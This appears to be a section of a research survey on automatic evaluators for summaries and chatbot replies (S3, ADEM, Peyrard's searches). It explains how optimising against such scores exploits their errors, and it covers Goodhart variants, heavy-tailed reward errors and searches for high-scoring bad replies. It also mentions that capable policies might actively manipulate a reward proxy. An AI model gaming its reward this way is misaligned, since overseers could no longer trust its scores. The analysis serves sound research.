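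Two topics from 2009 illustrate when the method works. Nearly all the articles in one covered the same Supreme Court hearing on displays of the Ten Commandments, so the important words were also the frequent ones, and the divergence had a correlation of 0.86 with Pyramid scores. The other topic was the opening of Hong Kong Disneyland, and its articles covered subjects such as ticket sales, feng shui and stray dogs. The divergence had a correlation of only 0.3 on this topic, while ROUGE had one of 0.84. The summary with the lowest divergence included hotel prices, which the reference writers had left out, and its Pyramid score was 0.13.

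Louis and Nenkova did not expect better features to produce a score that reliably recognises good content in every input. If such a score could be computed, they wrote, an ideal summariser would already exist. Liu and colleagues later made a similar point about dialogue, warning that judging replies might be as hard as writing them.

They also asked whether their measures would stay useful if developers optimised systems for them. They thought gaming was of little concern, since the measures were meant for tuning systems anyway. Finding the summary with the lowest divergence would also be difficult, because the exact search methods of the time required a score that could be split into a contribution from each sentence, and divergence can't be split that way.

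### Weighting features to match human scores

Peyrard, Botschen and Gurevych (2017), in *Learning to Score System Summaries for Better Content Selection Evaluation*, put references back in and fitted an evaluator called S3. It was not a deep network like ADEM, and instead combined 20 features that researchers had designed by hand. (Böhm and colleagues fitted a deep network to summary ratings in 2019.)

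| Feature | What it measures | What it needs besides the summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L | Shared words and word sequences | References |
| ROUGE-WE | The same, with partial credit for similar words | References |
| Frame overlap | Nouns and verbs that evoke the same kind of situation | References |
| Average word vector | General similarity of vocabulary | References |
| JS divergence from references | Difference in word proportions | References |
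| TF*IDF | Use of the source's distinctive words | Source articles |
| Coverage | Use of the source's frequent words | Source articles |
| KL and JS divergence from source | Difference in word proportions | Source articles |
| Redundancy | Share of words or word pairs that are not repeats | Nothing |

Peyrard and colleagues used an off-the-shelf regression method to predict human scores from these features. They trained it on all topics but one, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. One version used all 20 features, and another used only the six that had worked best, all of which require reference summaries. The results below are summary-level Spearman correlations, computed within each topic and then averaged.

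| Score | Responsiveness, 2008 | Pyramid, 2008 | Responsiveness, 2009 | Pyramid, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feature without references (JS divergence from source) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| JS divergence from references | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| S3, all features | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| S3, six features | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
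| Human Pyramid score | 0.66 | – | 0.64 | – |

Using references roughly doubled the correlation. Fitting to human scores added very little, since the better version of S3 beat the best single feature by less than 0.02 in every column. Adding the source-based features and the other weaker ones mostly made the fit worse. There seems to have been little left to gain on Responsiveness, since even the assessors' own Pyramid scores (bottom row) did only slightly better than S3.

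Peyrard and colleagues argued that S3 benefits from combining ROUGE with the divergence from the references, because the divergence has trouble identifying the very best summaries. Their evidence was Ndcg, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Against Responsiveness in 2008, ROUGE-2 had an Ndcg of 0.93 and the divergence only 0.38. More likely, the divergence scored so low because summaries with the highest divergence were ranked first, although low divergence means a good summary. Features with a Pearson correlation below 0.05 still got an Ndcg of about 0.6, so 0.38 is worse than an uninformative ranking would give.

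### Searching for the highest score

The TAC systems rarely wrote excellent summaries, so an evaluator fitted to their output has to extrapolate when it scores better ones. Peyrard and colleagues recognised this and tested S3 on summaries that they had produced by searching for high S3 scores. They used a genetic algorithm that Peyrard had published with Judith Eckle-Kohler in 2016:

1. It starts with a population of summaries, each a set of sentences copied from the articles.
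2. It changes some of them by swapping one sentence for another.
3. It makes new summaries by drawing sentences from the combined text of existing ones.
4. It scores the results, favours the high scorers, and repeats.

The algorithm needs only a score for each complete summary, so it can optimize measures like JS divergence that can't be split into sentence scores. For 15 topics, Peyrard and colleagues ranked the final population of 100 summaries by S3 score and took ten at even intervals. Two people rated these for Responsiveness. S3 had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.67 for ROUGE-2. The researchers took this as strong evidence that S3 is reliable outside its training range.

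However, the sample ranged from nearly random summaries to nearly the best the search could find. An evaluator can have a high correlation on such a sample by separating bad summaries from decent ones. The paper did not report how people rated the top-scoring summaries compared with those of an ordinary system, which a developer would need to know before optimising for S3.

Peyrard and Gurevych (2018), in *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization*, ran that comparison with a new evaluator. They wanted to use it to write summaries of new articles, which have no reference summaries, so they computed all its features from the source and the summary. These features included coverage, TF*IDF, overlap with the title, number of sentences, redundancy, and KL and JS divergence from the source. Peyrard and Gurevych fitted one linear regression to Pyramid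 scores and another to Responsiveness.

They expected from the start that a score fitted to about 50 rated summaries per topic, all fairly similar, might be wrongly high for unfamiliar summaries, and that the search would find these. For example, if rated summaries with five sentences tend to be better than those with three, a linear model extends the trend and gives a still higher score to a summary with fifteen sentences, although fifteen sentences in 100 words would be little more than fragments.

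As a safeguard, they fitted a third regression to summaries made for the purpose. For each feature, the genetic algorithm produced 100 summaries ranging from the lowest to the highest value it could reach. Nobody rated these, so the researchers used ROUGE-2 as a rough substitute for human scores. ROUGE-2 needs references, but only during training. The final score was

score = Pyramid model + 0.5 × Responsiveness model + 0.5 × ROUGE-2 model

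The Pyramid model ranked existing summaries better than any baseline, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.492 for the best baseline. The Responsiveness model reached 0.391, compared with 0.367. The Pyramid figures are not directly comparable with the table for S3 because they include a German dataset with only five rated summaries per topic, where correlations tend to be higher.

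Peyrard and Gurevych then used the genetic algorithm to maximise each score. Two people rated the resulting summaries for ten topics from each year, following the Responsiveness guidelines.

| How the summaries were chosen | Average human rating, 2008 | Average human rating, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| LexRank, a 2004 method that picks the most central sentences | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| ICSI, a 2009 method that covers frequent word pairs | 4.03 | 3.91 |
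| Search on JS divergence from source | 3.99 | 3.89 |
| Search on Pyramid model | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Search on Responsiveness model | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Search on ROUGE-2 model | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Search on combined score | 4.09 | 4.03 |

The Pyramid model correlated more closely with human scores than the JS divergence did, but the same search produced worse summaries with the Pyramid model in both years. In 2008, its summaries were rated below those of LexRank, which uses no human scores. Peyrard and Gurevych wrote that the models trained on human judgements "behave badly under optimization".

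The ratings cover few topics and the gaps are small, but ROUGE-2 recall shows the same ordering. It was 0.085 for the Pyramid model's summaries and 0.101 for those found with the divergence on the 2009 topics, and 0.078 and 0.112 on the German data. The search also limited the damage, because it could only select sentences that journalists had written, whereas a generator that writes word by word can make many more kinds of error.

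The combined score produced the highest-rated summaries, significantly better than the best baseline in both years. It also beat the ROUGE-2 model alone, so the human scores evidently helped. Peyrard and Gurevych credited the artificially varied summaries with keeping the search out of bad regions. This is plausible, but they did not test the two human-trained models together without the ROUGE-2 model. Some of the improvement may come from averaging several imperfect scores, since a summary then has to do well on all of them.

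### Disagreement among high-scoring summaries

In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (2019), Peyrard asked whether searches guided by different evaluators would find similar summaries. He ran the genetic algorithm separately on ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-WE, JS divergence from the references, and S3, keeping 400 summaries per topic for each evaluator. Removing duplicates left 160,523 summaries. He took those that beat LexRank's summary on at least one of the five scores, about 102 per topic, as the high-scoring range where current and future systems would operate.

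He compared the scores using Kendall's τ, the share of summary pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Pair of scores | TAC system summaries | All sampled summaries | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 and ROUGE-2 | 0.744 | 0.799 | 0.096 |
| S3 and ROUGE-WE | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.131 |
| S3 and JS divergence | 0.659 | 0.738 | −0.046 |
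| S3 and ROUGE-L | 0.571 | 0.709 | −0.200 |
| ROUGE-2 and JS divergence | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.284 |

S3 uses ROUGE-2 as one of its inputs. Excluding ties, the two metrics order 87 per cent of pairs the same way on the TAC summaries, but only 55 per cent in the high-scoring range. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent.

A developer would find it hard to choose between these scores using the TAC ratings. The scores' τ with human Pyramid scores ranged from 0.39 for ROUGE-L to 0.48 for S3, with ROUGE-2 at 0.45. But an optimiser soon leaves the range those ratings cover, and the summaries it then produces depend largely on which score it optimises. Peyrard concluded that at least some of the scores must differ greatly from human judgement outside that range, but he could not tell which ones without human ratings of those summaries.

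The sampling probably exaggerated the disagreement. A summary with a low ROUGE-L score could enter the high-scoring set only by doing well on another measure, which by itself lowers correlations. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) divided Peyrard's summaries into thirds by their average score over several metrics. The τ between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.69 over the full range, but only 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.32 in the middle and 0.49 at the top, so agreement for this pair was weaker within every third and weakened least among the high-scoring summaries. These values are averages that leave out topics where τ was not statistically significant, so they are probably too high.

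Bhandari and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the narrow range of scores, since summaries with similar scores are hard to rank. Peyrard had already rejected this explanation. His high-scoring set spanned 38 per cent of the full scale, yet the scores agreed well on the TAC summaries, which spanned only 35 per cent. The narrow range alone may not explain his result, but the negative correlations look more like a product of his selection rule than a general property of good summaries.

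The problem remains under either explanation, because an optimiser discards the obviously bad summaries early and must then choose among good ones, where these scores agree much less than they do over the full range. Both papers called for human judgements to determine which scores to trust.

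## Why agreement on a sample does not protect against optimisation

Peyrard's searches kept the summaries that scored highest and discarded the rest. Every optimiser does something similar, whether it picks the best of several candidates or trains a policy. This changes which of an evaluator's errors matter. To see how, write the score of a text as

score = quality + error

where quality is the average rating the text would get from a very large number of people, and error is the remainder.

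Suppose a text's quality is 2 or 4, equally often, and the evaluator's score is that quality plus an error of −1 or +1, equally often and regardless of quality. The possible scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5. The errors average zero, so the evaluator is right on average. But every text that scores 5 has an error of +1, so picking the highest score selects a favourable error along with good quality.

### Picking the best of 100

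Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If errors average zero,

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

The fraction on the right is r², the square of the correlation between score and quality. If score and quality are each measured in their own standard deviations from the mean, the formula becomes simply

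expected quality = r × score

If a chatbot writes 100 candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score, that score will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. If scores correlate with quality at r = 0.43, roughly ADEM's correlation on its test set, the reply's quality will average only 0.43 × 2.5 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. On average, 18 per cent of the raw score's lead over the mean reflects quality and 82 per cent is error.

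| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The highest-scoring reply is worse than its score suggests, but still much better than a random reply. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest version of the problem to solve, since Bayes' rule corrects the forecast. Here the correction multiplies every score by 0.43, which removes the overestimate but doesn't change which reply scores highest.

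Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality. Among the top 1 per cent of scores in this example, the correlation is only about 0.15. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normally distributed errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly.

In this model, quality never falls, however many candidates the chatbot writes. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed to the drop.

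### Rare, very large errors

A small change to the example makes quality fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a bug adds 4.3 standard deviations to the score of one reply in 1,000, chosen at random. The correlation between score and quality drops from 0.430 to 0.426, a change too small to detect in a correlation study of ordinary size. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates still has an average quality of about 1.0, but this falls to about 0.7 with 1,000 candidates and about 0.65 with 10,000. In a batch of 10,000, about ten replies get the bonus and one of them nearly always has the highest score, so the result is no better than picking the best of ten.

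With enough candidates, quality would start to climb again, because the bonus has a fixed size. Heavy-tailed errors, however, can be arbitrarily large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, the chance might fall as 1/x³, so that doubling x makes exceeding it eight times less likely. With a normal distribution, going from 3 to 6 standard deviations makes it more than a million times less likely.

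Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all texts as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error on a text of ordinary quality. If the tail of the error is instead lighter than any exponential curve, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without bound.

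El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The overall correlation between score and quality is above 0.99. As selection becomes stricter, average quality rises at first, then falls sharply towards its starting level. For errors like these, they suggest that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply to normally distributed errors, and when quality has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses and the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1.

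Text quality rated on a scale of 1 to 5 cannot have a heavy tail, but a score like ADEM's has no upper limit. The error in such a score could therefore be heavy-tailed, though the lack of a limit doesn't show that it is.

Developers often try to contain evaluator errors by penalising a policy for moving away from its starting version. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if scores have a heavy tail. A policy could produce a text whose score is 1,000 too high once in every 1,000 outputs, which raises its average score by 1 and leaves nearly everything else it writes unchanged. It can reach any average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes by using rarer texts with larger errors. The proof shows that such policies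 exist, but it does not show that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. One model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) looked roughly normally distributed. The other model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its results on random strings were ambiguous. A search for token strings that Starling would score highly found only small gains, on strings the chat model would almost never write. This is some evidence against heavy tails in these models. However, 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that affects one text in a million, and the tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them, because there were no human ratings to calculate the errors from.

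### Errors that depend on quality

Errors that are independent of a text's quality can cancel the benefit of selecting high-scoring texts, but they cannot make the selected texts worse on average than unselected ones, because a better text needs a smaller error in its favour to score above a given threshold. A search can lower average quality only if the errors favour bad texts in some way.

If the bug in the earlier example affected only gibberish, the best of 10,000 replies would usually be gibberish.

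Dependence between errors and quality can do damage even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator makes no error on texts whose quality is more than 1 from the average in either direction, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. Texts that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are middling texts with large positive errors. As the threshold keeps rising, average quality should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling texts need the smallest errors to pass it. Quality still falls over the lower thresholds that a search would reach first.

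El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the errors again average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse texts. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected texts falls without limit. A researcher who checked only the mean and variance of the evaluator's errors at each quality level would not detect the problem.

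Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied how the relationship between quality and error changes the effect of selecting for high scores. If quality and error are jointly normal, some correlation between them does not stop selection from raising quality. Their proof assumes that quality varies more than error, but their formula gives a rise whenever score and quality are positively correlated. In another example, the errors have a heavy tail and the large ones tend to fall on low-quality texts. Selection then drives quality down to its minimum, faster when the tail is lighter. So when errors depend on quality, how heavy the tail is does not reliably indicate the danger.

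Kwa and colleagues thought that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments most likely because the evaluator's errors were related to true quality. They suggested that texts scored far too highly may have features that people dislike, but called for more research into the cause.

### Texts unlike the rated ones

The results so far assume that the optimiser chooses from the same population of texts that the correlation describes. Picking the best of 100 replies from an unchanged chatbot roughly fits this assumption, but training the chatbot violates it by changing what the chatbot writes.

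An evaluator used as a reward can fail even if it has no random error. Suppose the true quality of a reply with L words is L − L²/40, and the rated sample contains replies of one to ten words, equally often. An evaluator that counts words has a correlation of 0.996 with quality on this sample. A policy trained to maximise the word count improves until its replies are 20 words long. After that, each extra word makes them worse, and at 40 words their quality is zero, lower than that of any reply in the sample.

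Rating another million replies of one to ten words would hardly change the correlation and would not reveal the problem, but rating a few 40-word replies would reveal it. Rare large errors in the original population are different, because a big enough sample would eventually include them. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem with longer replies to extrapolating beyond data instead of interpolating within them, and notes that it is harder to anticipate.

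Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure to be the main cause of the falls they measured. That was their interpretation, since dependence between error and quality could also explain the falls. The two explanations overlap, because unfamiliar texts may be both bad and overrated.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These problems are often grouped under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

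| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a text evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The best of 100 replies is worse than its score suggests |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | A word count rewards replies far longer than any in the sample |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, although the two were correlated | Cutting a reply short raises its score but doesn't make it more relevant |
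| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | A competitor tunes a system to the metric in order to win |

The regressional variant applies to every evaluator that isn't perfect. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases, both of which can affect a text evaluator. In one, a model learned from a limited range is too simple, as with the word count. In the other, the relationship being modelled changes past some point, so even a model that is exactly right within the range fails beyond it.

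The causal variant applies too. The human-written replies in ADEM's data were better and shorter than the rest, but a policy can shorten its replies without improving them. In Gao and colleagues' opposite example, informative answers tend to be long, and a reward model learns to prefer length.

Whether the adversarial variant applies depends on who or what is optimising, and it clearly applies to people. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports, citing a 2008 paper by Conroy and Dang, that entrants in an earlier summarisation competition tuned their systems for ROUGE until the scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, while human evaluations had hardly improved. A small dialogue model trained by policy gradient to score highly has no plan to deceive anyone, and the other three variants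 describe its failures well enough. Gao and colleagues reserved the adversarial label for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 they judged their own models too weak to do that, but warned that more capable ones might.

Manheim and Garrabrant offer these as simple models of mechanisms that often occur together. The models do not predict how large each effect will be or how much optimisation an evaluator can withstand.

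### Correcting a metric with human ratings

An evaluator can also misrank systems that nobody has optimised against it if its average error differs between them. Scoring more texts does not remove this bias.

Chaganty and colleagues measured this problem and tried to correct it. They collected about 10,000 human judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers rated news summaries by four systems on a scale of 1 to 3 for fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and edited the summaries to fix their faults. Workers also checked answers from four question-answering systems against source paragraphs.

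The automatic metrics gave low scores to many correct answers. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 1,100 were correct, but 74 per cent of those scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L. One system defined onomatopoeia correctly in its own words and scored 0.23. Only 19 wrong answers scored above 0.5. A developer could therefore fix many answers without raising the metric.

The metrics' accuracy also varied between systems. Word-overlap scores matched human judgements more closely for question-answering systems that copied text from the source. A poster by Chaganty and colleagues gives figures for each summarisation system. Those below are for VecSim, which compares a vector for the summary with one for the reference. They are correlations between VecSim's scores and the amount of editing a summary needed, with the sign reversed.

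| Summarisation system | VecSim's correlation with people | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| pointer | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| ml | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| ml+rl | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| All combined | 0.41 | – |

The combined correlation is higher than the correlation for any single system, presumably because VecSim also picks up differences between systems, as ADEM may have done.

Data efficiency, in the last column, is the number of human ratings needed without the metric divided by the number needed with it. To combine the two, Chaganty and colleagues used a standard statistical technique called control variates. People rate a random sample of n outputs from one system, while the metric scores all of its outputs. The estimate of the system's average quality is

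estimate = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − α gᵢ)

where yᵢ is the human rating of output i, and gᵢ is its metric score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the system's outputs. The constant α is the covariance between human and metric scores, which in practice comes from the same sample.

Suppose 100 sampled summaries have an average human rating of 2.30, and their metric scores average 0.2 because the sample happened to include some easy articles. If α is 0.1, the estimate is 2.30 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.28, which corrects for the easy articles. This correction doesn't bias the estimate towards summaries that the metric scores highly, because the metric scores average zero over the full set. If the metric is useless, α is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

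The data efficiency should be

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with average human judgement and γ is the noise in individual ratings, as a variance, relative to the variance in true quality. For overall summary quality, γ was 1.00. A metric with a correlation of 0.43 would then have an efficiency of 1.10, saving about 9 per cent of the ratings. Even a perfect metric would save only half, because noisy human ratings still have to establish the system's average.

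In practice, the efficiencies were about 1.08 to 1.15, a saving of 7 to 13 per cent. The figures for individual systems vary more, and those below 1 mean that the metric made the estimate less precise. This is probably because α is hard to estimate from a limited sample and the efficiency figures are noisy. With the noise that Chaganty and colleagues measured for editing (γ = 0.36), the formula predicts efficiencies of only 1.01 to 1.11 for the four correlations in the table.

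They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same ratings and metric scores has a lower worst-case variance. Larger savings would therefore need a better metric, less noisy ratings or stronger assumptions, for example about how individual raters behave. Asking workers to edit summaries instead of rating them cut the relative noise to about a third, but also changed what they were measuring.

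Chaganty and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, learned metrics had trouble generalising to different systems, though they gave no figures. Their estimator can use such a metric safely because it relies on fresh human ratings for each system. A policy in training is in effect a new system after every update, so developers would have to keep collecting ratings to track its true quality. Those ratings would show when average quality had begun to fall. But policy gradient needs a score for each reply, and because the estimator corrects only a system's average, those scores would still contain the metric's errors.

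## Tests that altered replies or searched for high-scoring ones

In 2019, Sai and colleagues looked for replies that ADEM scored wrongly. They altered good replies, making some changes that people would hardly notice and others that ruined the reply, and checked whether the scores changed accordingly. They also searched 470,000 tweets for the replies that ADEM scored highest.

The good replies came from the Microsoft Research Social Media Conversation Corpus, a set of three-turn Twitter conversations. Three crowd workers had rated each final reply on a scale of 1 to 5, and every reply in the corpus averaged at least 4. ADEM's scores for these replies averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. About 72 per cent of the scores were within one standard deviation of the average, and the highest was 4.19.

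Each reply apparently served as its own reference, which makes these scores more surprising. BLEU would have given an exact copy of the reference a perfect score. ADEM's training data contained no such copies, since the human replies in it were all newly written. In one example, someone suggests watching a film and the reference reply is "will it rain tonight?" Of the six replies that Sai and colleagues tried, the identical one scored lowest, at 2.22, and "? tonight rain it will" scored highest, at 2.70.

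### Checks with an obvious answer

Sai and colleagues borrowed the idea of using tests with a known right answer from a 2017 paper by Jiwei Li and others. That paper tested classifiers that tell human replies from machine replies. For instance, when both replies come from people, a good classifier should do no better than chance. For ADEM, Sai and colleagues chose four simple cases and decided what score each deserved.

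| Reply being scored | ADEM's average score | Ideal score, according to Sai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference reply | 2.75 | 5 |
| The conversation itself, repeated | 3.03 | 1 |
| Reply from a barely trained generator | 2.64 | 1 |
| Reference reply, with the generator's reply as the reference | 2.60 | 5 |

ADEM gave a higher score to a reply that repeated the conversation than to the reply a person gave, possibly because the starting values of its two weight matrices, M and N, tend to favour replies that resemble the conversation. If that were the reason, an exact copy of the reference should also have scored well, but it did not.

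The third row is weaker evidence because nobody rated the generator's replies. Sai and colleagues stopped training the generator after five passes through the data and assumed its replies would be bad, but some may have deserved more than a 1. ADEM did score the generator's replies lower than the human ones on average, though only by 0.11, a third of a standard deviation.

The ideal score of 5 in the last row is also a judgement. Sai and colleagues argued that a person would treat the reference as a rough guide and recognise a good reply even when the reference was poor. ADEM's average fell by just 0.15 when a machine's reply replaced the reference, though the perfect reference had not raised the score much either.

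### Reversed, jumbled and stripped replies

Sai and colleagues then altered the replies automatically and compared the new scores with the old ones. They also asked people to rate 150 examples of each of four alterations.

| Alteration | ADEM's average score | Pearson correlation with score before alteration | Share scoring higher than before | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64% | 4.83 |
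| 25 very common words removed | 2.80 | 0.60 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 2.69 | 0.78 | 38% | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 0.52 | 57% | 2.78 |
| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 0.29 | 51% | – |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 0.79 | 68% | – |
| Some words repeated at random | 2.70 | 0.91 | 38% | – |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47% | – |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 49% | – |

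Reversing every reply left the average at exactly 2.75. Sai and colleagues concluded that ADEM takes no account of syntax or meaning, but their own correlations suggest something slightly different. If reversal had no effect, the scores before and after would have a correlation of 1, and the actual figure was 0.52. With standard deviations of 0.34 before and 0.33 after, the change in a single reply's score has a standard deviation of

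√(0.34² + 0.33² − 2 × 0.52 × 0.34 × 0.33) ≈ 0.33

which is about as large as the whole spread of ADEM's scores. Word order did affect the scores, then, but reversal raised them about as often as it lowered them.

Removing punctuation had almost as large an effect, with a standard deviation of 0.31 by the same calculation, although people rated the replies without punctuation at 4.83 out of 5. A developer could not tell from a score change of 0.3 whether a reply's words had been scrambled or its punctuation removed.

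ADEM's clearest failure in the table is on replies reduced to their nouns, pronouns and verbs, because people rated these altered replies. They gave them an average of 2.78, far below the 4 or more that the original replies had received, while ADEM's average rose slightly to 2.80. Sai and colleagues assumed that people would give the jumbled and reversed replies low ratings, which is hard to dispute for most sentences, though a reversed two-word tweet may read well.

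It is less safe to assume, as they did, that replies keep their quality when words are replaced with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis* (Khalid and Lee, 2022) used WordNet to make replies deliberately unnatural, turning "Let me buy you lunch today to pay you back" into "allow me purchase you luncheon today to give you back". Khalid and Lee picked unlikely synonyms on purpose for a quarter of the words, but an automatic method can easily pick some by accident. Without knowing what people thought of the new sentences, we can't call the high correlation of 0.79 a success for ADEM.

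### A phrase that scored well everywhere

Sai and colleagues also tested stock replies, using each one in every conversation regardless of topic. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65 and "I will do" averaged 2.69, both a little below the average for human replies. "fantastic! how are you?" averaged 3.18 and beat the reference reply in 86.93 per cent of conversations.

ADEM's formula shows how this can happen. For a fixed conversation and reference, the score of a reply reduces to

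score = a′x − b

where x is the reply's list of numbers, a = (M′c + N′r)/β and b = α/β. ADEM's lists have 50 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the conversation be c = (1, 0) and the reference r = (0.5, 1). Let M and N be identity matrices, which leave a list unchanged, and let α = 0 and β = 1. Then a = c + r = (1.5, 1) and b = 0.

A sensible reply with x = (0.6, 0.9) scores 1.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the encoder turns some unrelated sentence into x = (3, 1), that sentence scores 1.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 5.5. Its score is higher mainly because its numbers are larger. If both lists were rescaled to a length of 1, each reply would score about 1.7.

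Only a depends on the conversation, so the average score of a reply over many conversations is ā′x − b, where ā is the average of a. Any reply whose vector x has a large component along ā will score well in most conversations, even if it is unrelated to them. The vector for "fantastic! how are you?" seems to lie roughly in that direction.

Two of the three stock replies scored below average, so in this test ADEM did not show the general bias towards generic replies that Lowe and colleagues had warned about. It favoured one phrase, probably by accident. Another training run might well have favoured a different one, but Lowe and colleagues had released only one trained ADEM, and outsiders could not train a second without the ratings. A linear score will nearly always favour some phrase in this way, though, and a developer can find it only by searching for it.

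Sai and colleagues also pointed out that if two good replies to a message both score 4, any reply whose list of numbers lies halfway between theirs must also score 4, because the formula is linear. A message such as "Shall we go out tonight?" has very different good replies, and a sentence that falls between them in the encoder's space may be nonsense. No choice of M and N can raise the scores of both good replies without also raising the score of the one in between. Sai and colleagues suggested that a non-linear scoring model might suit dialogue better.

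### Searching 470,000 stored replies

The altered replies show errors that somebody thought to test for. In a search, the evaluator's own scores decide which replies to examine. Sai and colleagues had access to ADEM's weights, and their search for each conversation went roughly as follows:

1. Work out how to change the reply's list of numbers so as to raise the score. They used a standard technique, guided backpropagation, but with a linear score the direction is just a.
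2. Move the list in that direction until the score reaches 4.6 to 4.9.
3. Find real sentences near that point, because an arbitrary list of numbers corresponds to no sentence. They looked up the 400 nearest replies among 470,000 that other researchers had selected from customer-service conversations on Twitter.
4. Score all 400 and keep the best.

They also scored all 470,000 replies for each conversation, to find the highest score that this store could provide.

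| Replies | Average ADEM score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 2.75 | 0.34 | 1.44 | 4.19 |
| Best of the 400 nearest | 3.62 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 4.3 |
| Best of all 470,000 | 3.93 | 0.24 | 3.39 | 4.7 |

People then rated 250 of the replies that ADEM had scored highest, giving them an average of 1.9 out of 5. Sai and colleagues had also planned to have people rank ADEM's top five replies for each conversation, but most were so bad that the raters had no preference.

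In one conversation, someone says they are getting over a cold. The original reply was "colds are no good, hope it clears away soon", which a person rated 5 and ADEM scored 2.9. The search found a tweet offering an autographed copy of something, with a link, which the person rated 1 and ADEM scored 3.9. In another conversation, a student says she will not graduate for two more years, and ADEM scored "better safe than sorry!" higher than a friendly remark about her age.

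The average of 1.9 has no baseline, because nobody rated random replies from the same store. Those would presumably have scored very badly, since people wrote them for other conversations. When the same group later sampled random replies for a different dataset, people judged 95 per cent of them irrelevant. A random tweet might therefore average little more than 1. If so, the replies ADEM scored highest were better than random ones, and its scores carried some information about quality even at the top of the range.

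Even without that baseline, the search shows a serious error in ADEM. People had given the original replies at least 4 on average and gave the search's choices 1.9, but ADEM scored the search's choices about a point higher than the originals. In a comparison of systems, ADEM would have ranked one that answers with misplaced tweets above the people who wrote the real replies.

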